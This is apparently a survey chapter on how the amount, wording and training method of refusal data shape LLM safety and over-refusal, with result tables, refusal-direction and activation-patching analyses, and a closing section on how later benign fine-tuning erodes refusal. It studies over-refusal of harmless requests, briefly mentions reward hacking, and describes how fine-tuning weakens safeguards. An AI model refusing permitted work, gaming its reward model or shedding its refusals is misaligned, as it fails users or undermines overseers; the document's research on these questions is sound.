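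By September 2026, OpenAI was using the safe completion rate as its main measure of how models handle difficult requests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines it by whether the model's reply and actions stay within policy, and applies it to agents as well as chat. A stock refusal of a harmful request would therefore count as a success, so the rate alone can't show whether replies have become more useful. OpenAI separately found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessors to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats.

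*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's activations towards explanations and constructive alternatives while trying to preserve its decisions about what to refuse. If steering can change the wording without changing those decisions, the two must be at least partly separate inside the model.

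## How many refusals to mix with helpful examples

A few hundred refusals can make a model much safer, even when they are mixed with 20,000 helpful examples. Adding more refusals usually brings smaller gains in safety and more over-refusal. No ratio of refusals to helpful examples works in general. The same ratio can make one model safer and another over-cautious, and with a poor set of safety examples it can make a model less safe.

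### Counting examples, tokens and loss

The share of refusals in a dataset depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. Suppose a dataset has 256 refusals of 20 tokens each and 1,024 helpful replies of 200 tokens each.

| Unit | Refusals | Helpful replies | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 256 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Reply tokens | 5,120 | 204,800 | 2.4% |

The refusals' weight in the loss depends on how the training code averages. If it sums the loss over all tokens, refusals supply 2.4% of the terms. If it first averages within each reply, every reply counts equally and refusals get 20% of the weight. In a sum over tokens that multiplies refusal losses by a and helpful losses by 1 − a, setting a = 0.5 leaves the refusals' share at 2.4%. Giving the two groups equal weight takes a = 40/41, or about 0.98.

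Neither share measures how strongly the refusals affect the model, because training makes larger corrections on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. With the first-token probabilities from the earlier example (0.001 for a refusal and 0.9 for a helpful reply), the 256 refusals account for about 94% of the first-token loss at the start of training.

The share of tokens also predicts over-refusal poorly. The reasons in Kim and Kim's data were much longer than the stock sentences, yet the models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests.

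### Early results with small amounts of safety data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran the first well-known experiment on how many refusals to mix into training data. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 of these safety examples.

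Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples (0.5% of the mixture) made its replies measurably less harmful. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5%) were enough for a substantial improvement. The safety examples did not reduce the model's general ability. On a sample from AlpacaEval, its win rate against an older reference model was 30% without safety examples and 33% with 2,000, a difference within the margin of error.

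Over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples. With 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the mixture, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest. They did not test this explanation, though it fits later evidence on borderline examples. Because they kept the number of helpful examples fixed, the number and share of refusals rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

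Meta varied the amount of safety data in a similar way while developing Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that with more safety data, the average safety score improved considerably, the most unsafe replies gradually disappeared, and the helpfulness score stayed roughly stable. Over-refusal rose, but even with all the safety data it was only about 0.05% on Meta's ordinary helpfulness requests. It was much higher on a set of borderline requests, where the model sometimes refused because of words such as "bomb". A developer who tested only ordinary requests could therefore keep adding refusals without noticing the rise in over-refusal.

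### From 256 to 2,048 refusals

The wording of the refusals strongly affects how much over-refusal grows as the number of refusals increases. Kim and Kim repeated their main experiment with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. They say the set-up was otherwise identical, so the number of ordinary examples presumably stayed at 1,024. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered, by Kim and Kim's strict standard.

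| Refusals | Share of all examples | Stock sentence alone | Stock sentence and reason | Reason alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 67% | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With stock sentences alone, Llama answered a third as many harmless questions at the end of the series as at the start. With reasons alone, it answered about 70% throughout, even when two-thirds of its training examples were replies to harmful requests. The number of harmful requests rose equally in both cases, so it can't by itself explain the decline with stock sentences.

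The results for full refusals, in the middle column, are harder to explain. Full refusals open with the same kind of stock sentence, and at 256 examples they caused more over-refusal than the sentence alone, but adding more of them made little difference. Perhaps the varied reasons in full refusals keep training the model to use the content of the request, while more copies of a bare refusal only make it refuse more often.

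The contrast is smaller in other models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance on XSTest fell by 11 percentage points both with stock sentences alone (from 31% to 20%) and with reasons alone (from 65% to 54%). In Gemma 2 9B, it fell by 10 points with stock sentences and 8 with reasons. So giving reasons does not always keep compliance from falling as refusals are added, though all four models still answered far more harmless questions when trained on reasons alone than on stock sentences alone.

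The extra refusals improved safety little on direct requests. Llama complied with at most 3% of AdvBench in every run, including those with only 256 refusals. Kim and Kim did not report how compliance with disguised harmful requests, where there was more room for improvement, changed as refusals were added. The larger datasets also required more training steps. With ten passes through the data in batches of 64, the smallest mixture takes 200 steps and the largest 480, so some of the change may come from the additional steps.

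*Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the make-up of the safety data, not its share of the mixture. In some safety examples, the reply reflects on whether the request is safe. The experiment raised the proportion of these examples in the safety data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. As the proportion rose, over-refusal in Llama 2 7B fell, while safety and general performance stayed about the same.

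### A search for the best mixture

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, searched directly for a good ratio and settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 borderline ones. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca to follow instructions, then on 600 to 1,800 harmful requests with safe replies. Unsafe replies fell from 2.75% to 0.70%, with little improvement beyond about 1,200 examples. Next, they combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 of these examples with 600 to 1,400 borderline ones, making 15 mixtures. The table shows some of the results.

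| Safety examples | Borderline examples | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.50% | 1.0% |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.05% | 1.6% |

Adding borderline examples clearly helps, but the exact ratio to use is unclear. Li and colleagues tested on 2,000 harmful and 500 harmless requests, so the difference between the mixtures with 1,200 and 1,400 examples of each kind amounts to a single request on each measure. They chose 1,200 of each partly because that dataset is small and evenly balanced.

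The test requests also came from the same collections as the training requests, which made over-refusal look much rarer than it was. The model trained on the chosen mixture refused 34.8% of harmless questions on XSTest, compared with 1.4% on the search's own test requests. The table shows a more informative comparison, which keeps the total at 2,400 examples and uses outside tests. Its figures are averages over six sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones.

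| Training examples | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 1,200 safety, 1,200 borderline | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 borderline | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the safety examples with borderline ones halved over-refusal and added about two percentage points of unsafe replies. Replacing the rest reduced over-refusal by another 10 points but increased unsafe replies by 23 points. Of these three mixtures, the even one is therefore a sensible compromise, although the best ratio could be quite a bit higher or lower.

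Li and colleagues' one-to-one ratio is not comparable with the ratios in the earlier experiments. Their mixture contains no ordinary helpful examples, because the model had already learned from 52,000 of them in the previous stage. Kim and Kim's one-to-four mixture contains only ordinary helpful examples, with none deliberately chosen to be borderline.

The total amount of data matters as well as the ratio. Li and colleagues also trained the model on WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples that includes both harmful and borderline requests, and on a random sample of 2,400 of them, which should have roughly the same ratio. Unsafe replies were 10.8% with the full dataset and 17.7% with the sample, and over-refusal was 28.5% and 36.8%. No change of ratio in the comparison above improved both rates.

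The gains were much smaller with TRIDENT-Edge, a dataset that contains only harmful requests and safe replies. Using all 19,000 examples instead of 2,400 reduced unsafe replies from 2.3% to 2.0% and over-refusal from 52.1% to 49.2%. The model had evidently already learned most of what it could from such examples, and without harmless requests it had little chance to learn when not to refuse.

### Why one ratio gives different results

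The balance between unsafe replies and refusals of harmless requests depends on the starting model. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on the same 2,400 examples, it gave more unsafe replies than Llama (9.7% against 4.4%) and refused fewer harmless requests (15.9% against 27.7%). Qwen would probably need a larger share of safety examples to match Llama's safety. The two models differ in size, pretraining and earlier instruction tuning, so the cause is unclear. Size can matter within a model family. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to reach comparable safety.

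The quality of the safety examples can matter more than their number. Training a chat model on tasks such as mathematics and translation can weaken refusal. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on such tasks and mixed in safety data to prevent this. In one experiment with school mathematics problems, they varied the proportion of safety data. Harmful compliance usually fell as over-refusal on XSTest rose. But adding more examples from BeaverTails, a large public safety dataset, made the models less safe. A small amount of data from another dataset, Aegis, helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes raised harmful compliance again. Zhang and colleagues suggest the models may have overfitted to the few kinds of harm the added examples covered.

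They then fixed the ratio at one safety example per 100 task examples and compared datasets and ways of choosing examples from them. The table shows harmful compliance, averaged over seven tasks.

| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
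| BeaverTails, refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Random examples from Aegis made all three models safer, while the same number from BeaverTails made them less safe. One reason is that some BeaverTails examples aren't refusals and train the model to comply. In one, the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the reply starts to explain how. Keeping only refusals of harmful requests removed much of the damage, but Llama and Qwen still did worse than with no safety examples. Either the filter missed some bad replies or the remaining refusals didn't help for another reason.

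DataRx chooses refusals that contradict the model's current behaviour. For each harmful request, it compares the activations for the dataset's reply and the model's own reply, and favours requests where the dataset's reply is much closer to a typical refusal. This seems to help, since DataRx beat the balanced selection of refusals in every model (last row of the table).

In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues divided harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then paired every request with the same stock refusal. In all three models, training on the requests the model had answered led to lower harmful compliance than training on those it had refused. This supports the idea that surprising replies cause larger corrections. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how openly harmful the requests are, so surprise may not be the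 whole explanation.

The grammatical form of a request can matter. Bianchi and colleagues found that training on refusals of questions, such as how to break into a house, was less effective against harmful instructions than training on refusals of instructions. A dataset could therefore have many refusals but too few of the kind that a particular use requires.

The effect of helpful examples depends heavily on how closely their requests resemble the harmful ones. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, 248 matched helpful examples prevented more over-refusal than about 22,000 general ones. A ratio of refusals to helpful examples that counts both kinds together omits this difference, which mattered most in those experiments.

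### Activations as the share of refusals grows

Most of these experiments measured only replies, but in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined activations at 11 ratios. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on sets of 100,000 examples, raising the share of safety examples from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Because the total was fixed, each increase also removed helpful examples.

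For each trained model, Liu and colleagues collected last-token activations from all layers and found the directions along which the activations varied most. They then calculated the cosine between the third of these directions and the matching direction in the model trained without safety examples. The table shows five of the 11 ratios.

| Share of safety examples | Cosine with the model trained on none | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
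|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Across all 11 models, the correlation between the two measures is −0.94, so over-refusal was higher where activations had changed more. Adding the first tenth of the safety data also changed over-refusal more than any other step did. In a separate comparison, training only on safety examples changed this direction much more than training only on other single subjects did, so the shift is probably not just a general effect of changing the training data.

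The correlation doesn't show that the change in activations caused the refusals, since the share of safety data could have caused both. The 63% refusal rate on harmless questions is also puzzling for a model trained without any safety examples. The measure may count other kinds of failure as refusals, or the remaining data may contain refusals. The model has only one billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

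Liu and colleagues' explanation is also inconsistent. They argue that safety data cause over-refusal by concentrating the variation in activations along a few directions, and they propose an extra loss term to prevent this. But their formula for the term rewards concentration, and training with it raised the model's score for answering harmless XSTest questions from 0.51 to 0.86. If the formula is correct as printed, concentration can't be causing the over-refusal.

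They attribute the problem to repetitive refusals. In one safety dataset, 4.8% of the two-word sequences in replies were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general replies. Two other safety datasets were less repetitive, at 10.3% and 15.2%. Their experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of harmful content, because raising the share of safety data increases both.

The measure also gives little information about how the model represents harm. The third direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to harmfulness or refusal, and Liu and colleagues did not track the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction as the ratio changed. It is therefore unknown whether adding refusals changes how a model recognizes harm or only makes it more likely to refuse.

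Zhang and colleagues also measured activations, but compared different refusals rather than different numbers of refusals. The refusals DataRx ranked highest generally shifted the models' activations on harmful requests further than those it ranked lowest. The internal effect of refusal training, like its effect on replies, thus depends on which requests the examples contain as well as how many examples there are.

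## How the training method changes the result

Training on similar examples can change a model's internals in different ways, depending on the training method. In Jain and colleagues' toy experiment, DPO and supervised fine-tuning produced almost identical behaviour, but DPO pushed the activations of safe and unsafe requests further apart. Studies of real language models also find differences between methods, but these are harder to interpret because changing the method usually changes the data too. Preference training needs a rejected reply for every request, and training on reasoning needs longer replies.

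### Three ways to train the same models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. Plain imitation was supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 requests from Alpaca and 4,000 from BeaverTails. Imitation with reasoning used the same loss and differed only in the replies, which first assessed whether the request was harmful.

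Their preference method was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which adds a comparison to the imitation loss:

L = − log p(y⁺|x) − β · log σ( log [ odds(y⁺|x) / odds(y⁻|x) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, p is the geometric mean of a reply's token probabilities, and the odds are p / (1 − p). Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't use a frozen copy of the model. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the comparison a small part of the loss. For example, if p is 0.3 for the preferred reply and 0.6 for the rejected one, the imitation term is 1.20 and the weighted comparison term is 0.15.

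The table shows harmful compliance on two sets of harmful requests, many of them disguised, and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model and training | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
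| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, imitation with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, imitation with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Of the three methods, plain imitation led to the most over-refusal in every model and the most harmful compliance on StrongREJECT. The other two methods therefore improved on it in both respects, rather than trading one kind of error for the other. ORPO gave the lowest harmful compliance throughout. Reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and nearly eliminated it in Gemma. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that models over-refuse less when their training replies give reasons instead of opening with a stock refusal.

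Some of these differences may come from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted over-refusals by keyword, so Gemma's 0.8% may leave out refusals worded in other ways. They measured harmful compliance with a model judge that looks for harmful content, so an incompetent answer can pass as safe. This could matter for Llama, which answered only 28.5% of 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly after ORPO, compared with 35.5% after plain imitation and the 25% expected from guessing.

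### What varied besides the objective

ORPO used a different set of requests from imitation, although Nguyen and colleagues describe their comparison as holding the training data fixed. To find rejected replies for ORPO, they matched the 4,000 BeaverTails requests against the original BeaverTails dataset, which produced a training set of 11,179 examples. That is fewer than the 16,000 Alpaca requests alone, so the ORPO models must have missed many of the ordinary helpful examples, perhaps all. With the same batch size and three passes through the data, ORPO training also took only about 260 steps, compared with about 470 for imitation.

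If the ORPO models were trained on no ordinary helpful examples, their over-refusal is surprisingly low, because models trained on refusals alone usually refuse far more than a third of XSTest. The rejected replies may have limited over-refusal by showing the model what to avoid, or many of the preferred replies may not have been refusals. Training a model to imitate only the preferred replies would help separate these explanations.

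Both kinds of imitation use the same training objective, so any difference between their results must come from the replies. Adding reasoning written by GPT-4o made the replies longer and less uniform as well as more explicit about harm, so this comparison can't separate the effects of those changes.

### Refusal directions after each method

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In all three models, each method's direction differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. Training on reasoning produced the most distinct direction. The directions from plain imitation and ORPO were closer to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in Gemma's later layers. This may be partly because ORPO with a β of 0.1 is mostly imitation.

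The choice of requests explains little of the divergence. When the researchers resampled the requests, the new directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original ones, except in Qwen's early and middle layers, where it was 0.7 to 0.8. Repeating the same training method with different random seeds would show how much the directions diverge by chance, but the study used only one seed.

The direction's strength is its length divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. In Llama and Qwen models trained with plain imitation or ORPO, the strength peaked about two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through the network, then declined. In the versions trained on reasoning, it built up gradually with no sharp peak. Gemma didn't follow this pattern. Its reasoning version had one group of strong layers around layer 25 and another near layer 36, and its ORPO version was strongest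 in the late layers.

The gradual rise could simply reflect when each model chooses between refusing and answering. After plain imitation, a model has to choose at the first token. A model that reasons first can start with the same marker for every request and choose later, so its activations at the end of the prompt need not contain a strong refusal signal. This fits Qwen, which always reasoned before replying, better than Llama, whose reasoning version sometimes refused direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning. Measuring the direction again at the end of the reasoning would test this explanation.

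### Which components affect refusal

Activation patching gives causal evidence that the methods differ. Nguyen and colleagues patched components one at a time from harmless requests into harmful ones and measured the change in L, the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token:

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

Suppose L is 4 for the harmful request and −2 for the harmless one. If patching a component lowers L from 4 to 1, the effect is (−3) / (−6) = 0.5, so that component accounts for half the difference. A negative effect means the component was suppressing refusal.

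When Llama was trained by plain imitation, the largest effect came from an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal (−0.33). When it was trained on reasoning, the largest effect came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, plain imitation and ORPO both produced many components with similar positive effects (0.24 to 0.47), while training on reasoning produced a few components with uneven effects, including an MLP that opposed refusal (−0.44). In Qwen, MLPs dominated under every method.

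The training method changes which components matter, but not in the same way in every model. Nguyen and colleagues link Gemma's evenly spread effects to its high over-refusal, since both appeared after plain imitation and ORPO. In Llama, however, ORPO also spread the effects evenly but led to the least over-refusal of the three methods. The measurements also vary somewhat between runs. When the researchers ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless requests changed from refusal to compliance.

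Adding the refusal direction reduced harmful compliance more at the layers where the direction was strongest than at the layers where patching had the largest effect. In Gemma's reasoning version, harmful compliance fell from 36.0% to 17.2% at the first set of layers and from 38.0% to 32.8% at the second. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the first set as where the model recognises harm and the second as where it carries out the refusal. But activations grow with depth and the first set came earlier in the model, so the added vector was probably larger relative to the activations there, which alone could explain the difference.

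### Preference training as a measure of difference

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, offer a theory of why preference training separates harmful from harmless requests. They treat the preferred request–reply pairs as samples from one distribution, D⁺, and the rejected pairs as samples from another, D⁻. A divergence, such as the KL divergence, measures how much the two differ. The model's score for a reply is

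r(x, y) = β · log [ p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ]

where p_ref is the probability before training. Training raises this score on D⁺ and lowers it on D⁻. For several methods, Haldar and colleagues prove that the lowest loss a model can reach depends only on a divergence between the two distributions. Their own method, KLDO, minimises

L = − mean of r over D⁺ + log( mean of eʳ over D⁻ )

and the lowest possible value is minus the KL divergence of D⁺ from D⁻. Haldar and colleagues match two other preference methods, KTO and BCO, to other standard divergences, and DPO to one of its own.

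In theory, KLDO's best solution with β = 1 multiplies the old probability of each reply by p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x), which is how much more common the reply is among preferred replies than among rejected ones. The effect therefore depends on how sharply the preferred and rejected replies in the dataset differ.

A compliance–refusal dataset maximizes the contrast by pairing each request with one reply that complies and one that refuses. It labels the refusal as preferred only if the request is harmful. Ordinary preference data often pair answers that differ in quality but much less in whether they refuse. The table applies the formula to invented proportions for a model that initially refuses 10% of all requests.

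| | Compliance–refusal data | Ordinary preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refusals among preferred replies | 90% | 60% |
| Harmful requests: refusals among rejected replies | 10% | 30% |
| Harmless requests: refusals among preferred replies | 10% | 5% |
| Harmless requests: refusals among rejected replies | 90% | 5% |
| Harmful requests refused after training | 90% | 28% |
| Harmless requests refused after training | 0.1% | 10% |

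Training on compliance–refusal data multiplies the odds of refusing a harmful request by 81 and divides the odds of refusing a harmless one by 81. Training on the ordinary data multiplies the odds by 3.5 for harmful requests and doesn't change them for harmless ones. Haldar and colleagues argue that training teaches a model to classify requests by safety, in the sense that anyone who saw only the replies of the model trained on compliance–refusal data could tell which requests were harmful.

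### How far apart the requests end up

To measure separation inside a model, Haldar and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya distance between the activations of safe and harmful requests, taken from the last layer at the last token. For two distributions p and q over activations a,

D = − log ∫ √( p(a) · q(a) ) da

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For two bell-shaped clusters in one dimension, each with standard deviation s and with centres d apart, the distance is d² / (8s²). Centres four standard deviations apart give a distance of 2.

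Haldar and colleagues found that compliance–refusal data led to stronger separation and safer models than ordinary preference data. The figures in the table come from Papernotes' unofficial summary of the paper, *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, and appear to be for KLDO. A higher robustness score means a safer model.

| Model | Separation, compliance–refusal | Separation, ordinary | Robustness, compliance–refusal | Robustness, ordinary |
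|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 9.19 | 3.34 | 92.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 5.75 | 4.53 | 95.0 | 31.1 |

Separation and safety did not increase proportionally. In Qwen, separation nearly tripled while robustness rose by half, but in Llama, separation rose by only about a quarter while robustness tripled. Papernotes reports a correlation of −0.82 between separation and harmful compliance on one test across all the models and methods, so separation is a useful but rough indicator of safety.

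A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises harm better. With equal numbers of safe and harmful requests, the best possible classifier makes errors on at most ½e⁻ᴰ of them. At a distance of 3.34, the lowest in the table, that is under 2%. If the estimates are accurate, the activations of every model in the table contained nearly all the information needed to separate the requests. The last layer at the last token also directly determines how the reply begins, so greater separation there could come entirely from a stronger commitment to refusing or answering, with no change in how the model represents harm earlier.

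The result also depends on where the replies come from. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning on replies that the model writes during training, where the contrast is between replies with above-average and below-average rewards. In safety training, a learned reward model has to supply those rewards, and the model in training can exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. Adding fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies reduced this problem because their labels don't depend on the reward model.

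### A preference dataset that weakened refusal

Preference training can also make a model refuse less. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (*Anatomy of Post-Training*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. Before running DPO, they used a sparse autoencoder on about 260,000 pairs of replies to find features that were more common in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. They predicted that these features would become more common in the model's own replies. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes that DPO produced.

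The analysis found preferred replies that complied with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after DPO. In one example, the earlier checkpoint refused an unsafe request and redirected the user, while the DPO model mostly complied and added disclaimers. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, both ordinary and borderline. Bhalla and colleagues found the same loss of safety in other models with up to 70 billion parameters.

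Preference training strengthened refusal in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment but weakened it here, so choosing a preference objective doesn't determine the outcome. The formula from KLDO shows how the preference pairs could determine it. By that formula, if refusals made up 20% of the preferred replies to harmful requests and 30% of the rejected ones, the odds of refusing would fall by about 40%.

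Bhalla and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of the objective. They kept the Dolci pairs but changed the reward to

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly a reply expresses some concept, such as refusal, and λ sets the size of the correction. A negative λ rewards the concept instead of discouraging it. Of the methods they tried, this was the only one that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. Removing the offending examples could stop the model from learning to comply, but it couldn't teach more refusal than the remaining data contained. Since the starting checkpoint and the dataset stayed the same, these results are better evidence than the ORPO comparison that the objective itself matters.

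### Whether an earlier refusal vector still works

Nguyen and colleagues compared the angles between refusal directions, but angles can't show whether a direction from one model would still control refusal in another. Bhalla and colleagues tested this within a single line of training. They computed a refusal vector from the checkpoint before DPO, added it at increasing strengths to models that had been trained further, and recorded how often each model refused.

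Refusals followed an S-shaped curve as the old vector's strength increased, so the vector could still control refusal after further training. It was less effective in models where the researchers had added the refusal vector during training on the preferred replies, intending to amplify refusal. A vector recomputed from the later model was also weaker than expected, though by a smaller amount. The training had therefore affected the refusal direction itself, and rotation away from the old vector can't fully explain the result.

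Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model learned to work around the intervention. Some of the preferred replies complied with harmful requests, so the model had to learn to comply while the added vector pushed it to refuse. In DeepRefusal, a model instead learned to refuse while the refusal direction was missing. In both cases, the model learned to rely less on that direction.

Adding the vector while the model processed the rejected replies worked better. Some of those replies were refusals, which DPO would normally make less likely. Because the vector already accounted for the refusal, DPO did less to train it out of the model. The vector stayed about as effective as it was after filtering the data or changing the reward. Whether a refusal direction survives further training therefore depends on both which replies the dataset marks as preferred and what the model has to learn while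 that direction is active.

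## How later helpful training weakens refusal

Further training can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the data is entirely harmless, such as school mathematics or everyday instructions. We can get some indication of what the refusal examples had changed in the model from what it loses and how easily it can relearn it.

Researchers have three main explanations for why later helpful training weakens refusal. It may push the weights in the opposite direction from refusal training, it may move harmful requests out of the region of activations that leads to refusal, or it may break the link between recognising harm and refusing. The third explanation has the best support, but nobody has shown where the link breaks. Some of the largest reported drops in refusal probably reflect general damage to the model.

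### How much refusal a model loses

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They either changed all the weights or used LoRA, which limits the change to a few directions. The table shows harmful compliance on the HEx-PHI test set and knowledge scores on MMLU.

| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful compliance | Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU |
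|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

After training on only 100 everyday examples, Llama answered three-quarters of the harmful requests. But its MMLU score also fell by almost 14 points, so the training had damaged much more than refusal. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left harmful compliance at 2.4%, lower than before training, and hardly affected MMLU. The collapse therefore depends on how training changes the weights as well as on the content of the examples.

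Other runs are better evidence that refusal is especially fragile. Fine-tuning all of Qwen's weights on 100 examples raised harmful compliance by 56 points and lowered its MMLU score by less than five. LoRA training on 5,000 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score by only about three points, but the model then answered 44.8% of harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues also compared refusal with other skills learned through fine-tuning. They trained Llama on science questions, then on the 100 Alpaca examples, and its science score fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. This loss was much smaller than the loss of refusal, but the original chat model had already scored 92.6%, so the science training had not added any skill for the later examples to remove. News knowledge in Qwen is a fairer comparison, because the news training raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the later examples lowered it only to 37.9.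 In Llama, however, the news score ended lower than it had been before the news training.

Refusal weakened less in some other experiments. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on three harmless tasks. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after school mathematics, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after dialogue summaries.

Training on more refusals beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues made versions of both models with 256 or 10,000 extra refusal examples, and all of them started with 0% harmful compliance. After 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama versions complied with 85.7% and 59.6% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% for the model without extra refusals. Both Qwen versions ended up less safe than the one without extra refusals. Harmful compliance in a Llama version trained to refuse with DPO rose from 0% to 67.0%.

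On another test, StrongREJECT, the 10,000 refusals raised Llama's safety score from 44.8% to 90.5%, and the 100 helpful examples lowered it to 47.0%, almost back to where it started. On HEx-PHI, though, the model ended up far less safe than the original chat model, which suggests that the helpful examples did more than cancel the effect of the extra refusals.

### Conflicting gradients

Helpful training might weaken refusal because the two kinds of example pull the weights in opposite directions. Let g_help be the gradient of the loss on helpful examples and g_refuse the gradient of the loss on refusals. A small training step on the helpful examples, with learning rate η, changes the loss on refusals by about

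−η (g_help · g_refuse)

The gradients conflict when this dot product is negative, because a step that improves helpful replies then makes refusals less likely. Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of the helpful gradient before the step:

g′ = g_help − (g_help · g_refuse / ‖g_refuse‖²) g_refuse

Suppose g_help is (3, −1) and g_refuse is (0, 2). Their dot product is −2 and the squared length of g_refuse is 4, so g′ = (3, −1) + ½ (0, 2) = (3, 0). The new step still improves the helpful replies and, if small, leaves the loss on refusals unchanged.

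In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the two gradients while varying the share of harmful answers in the training data. It was −0.16 when all the answers were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. Conflict between the gradients can therefore explain why training on harmful answers weakens refusal, but it doesn't obviously explain why training on harmless ones does too.

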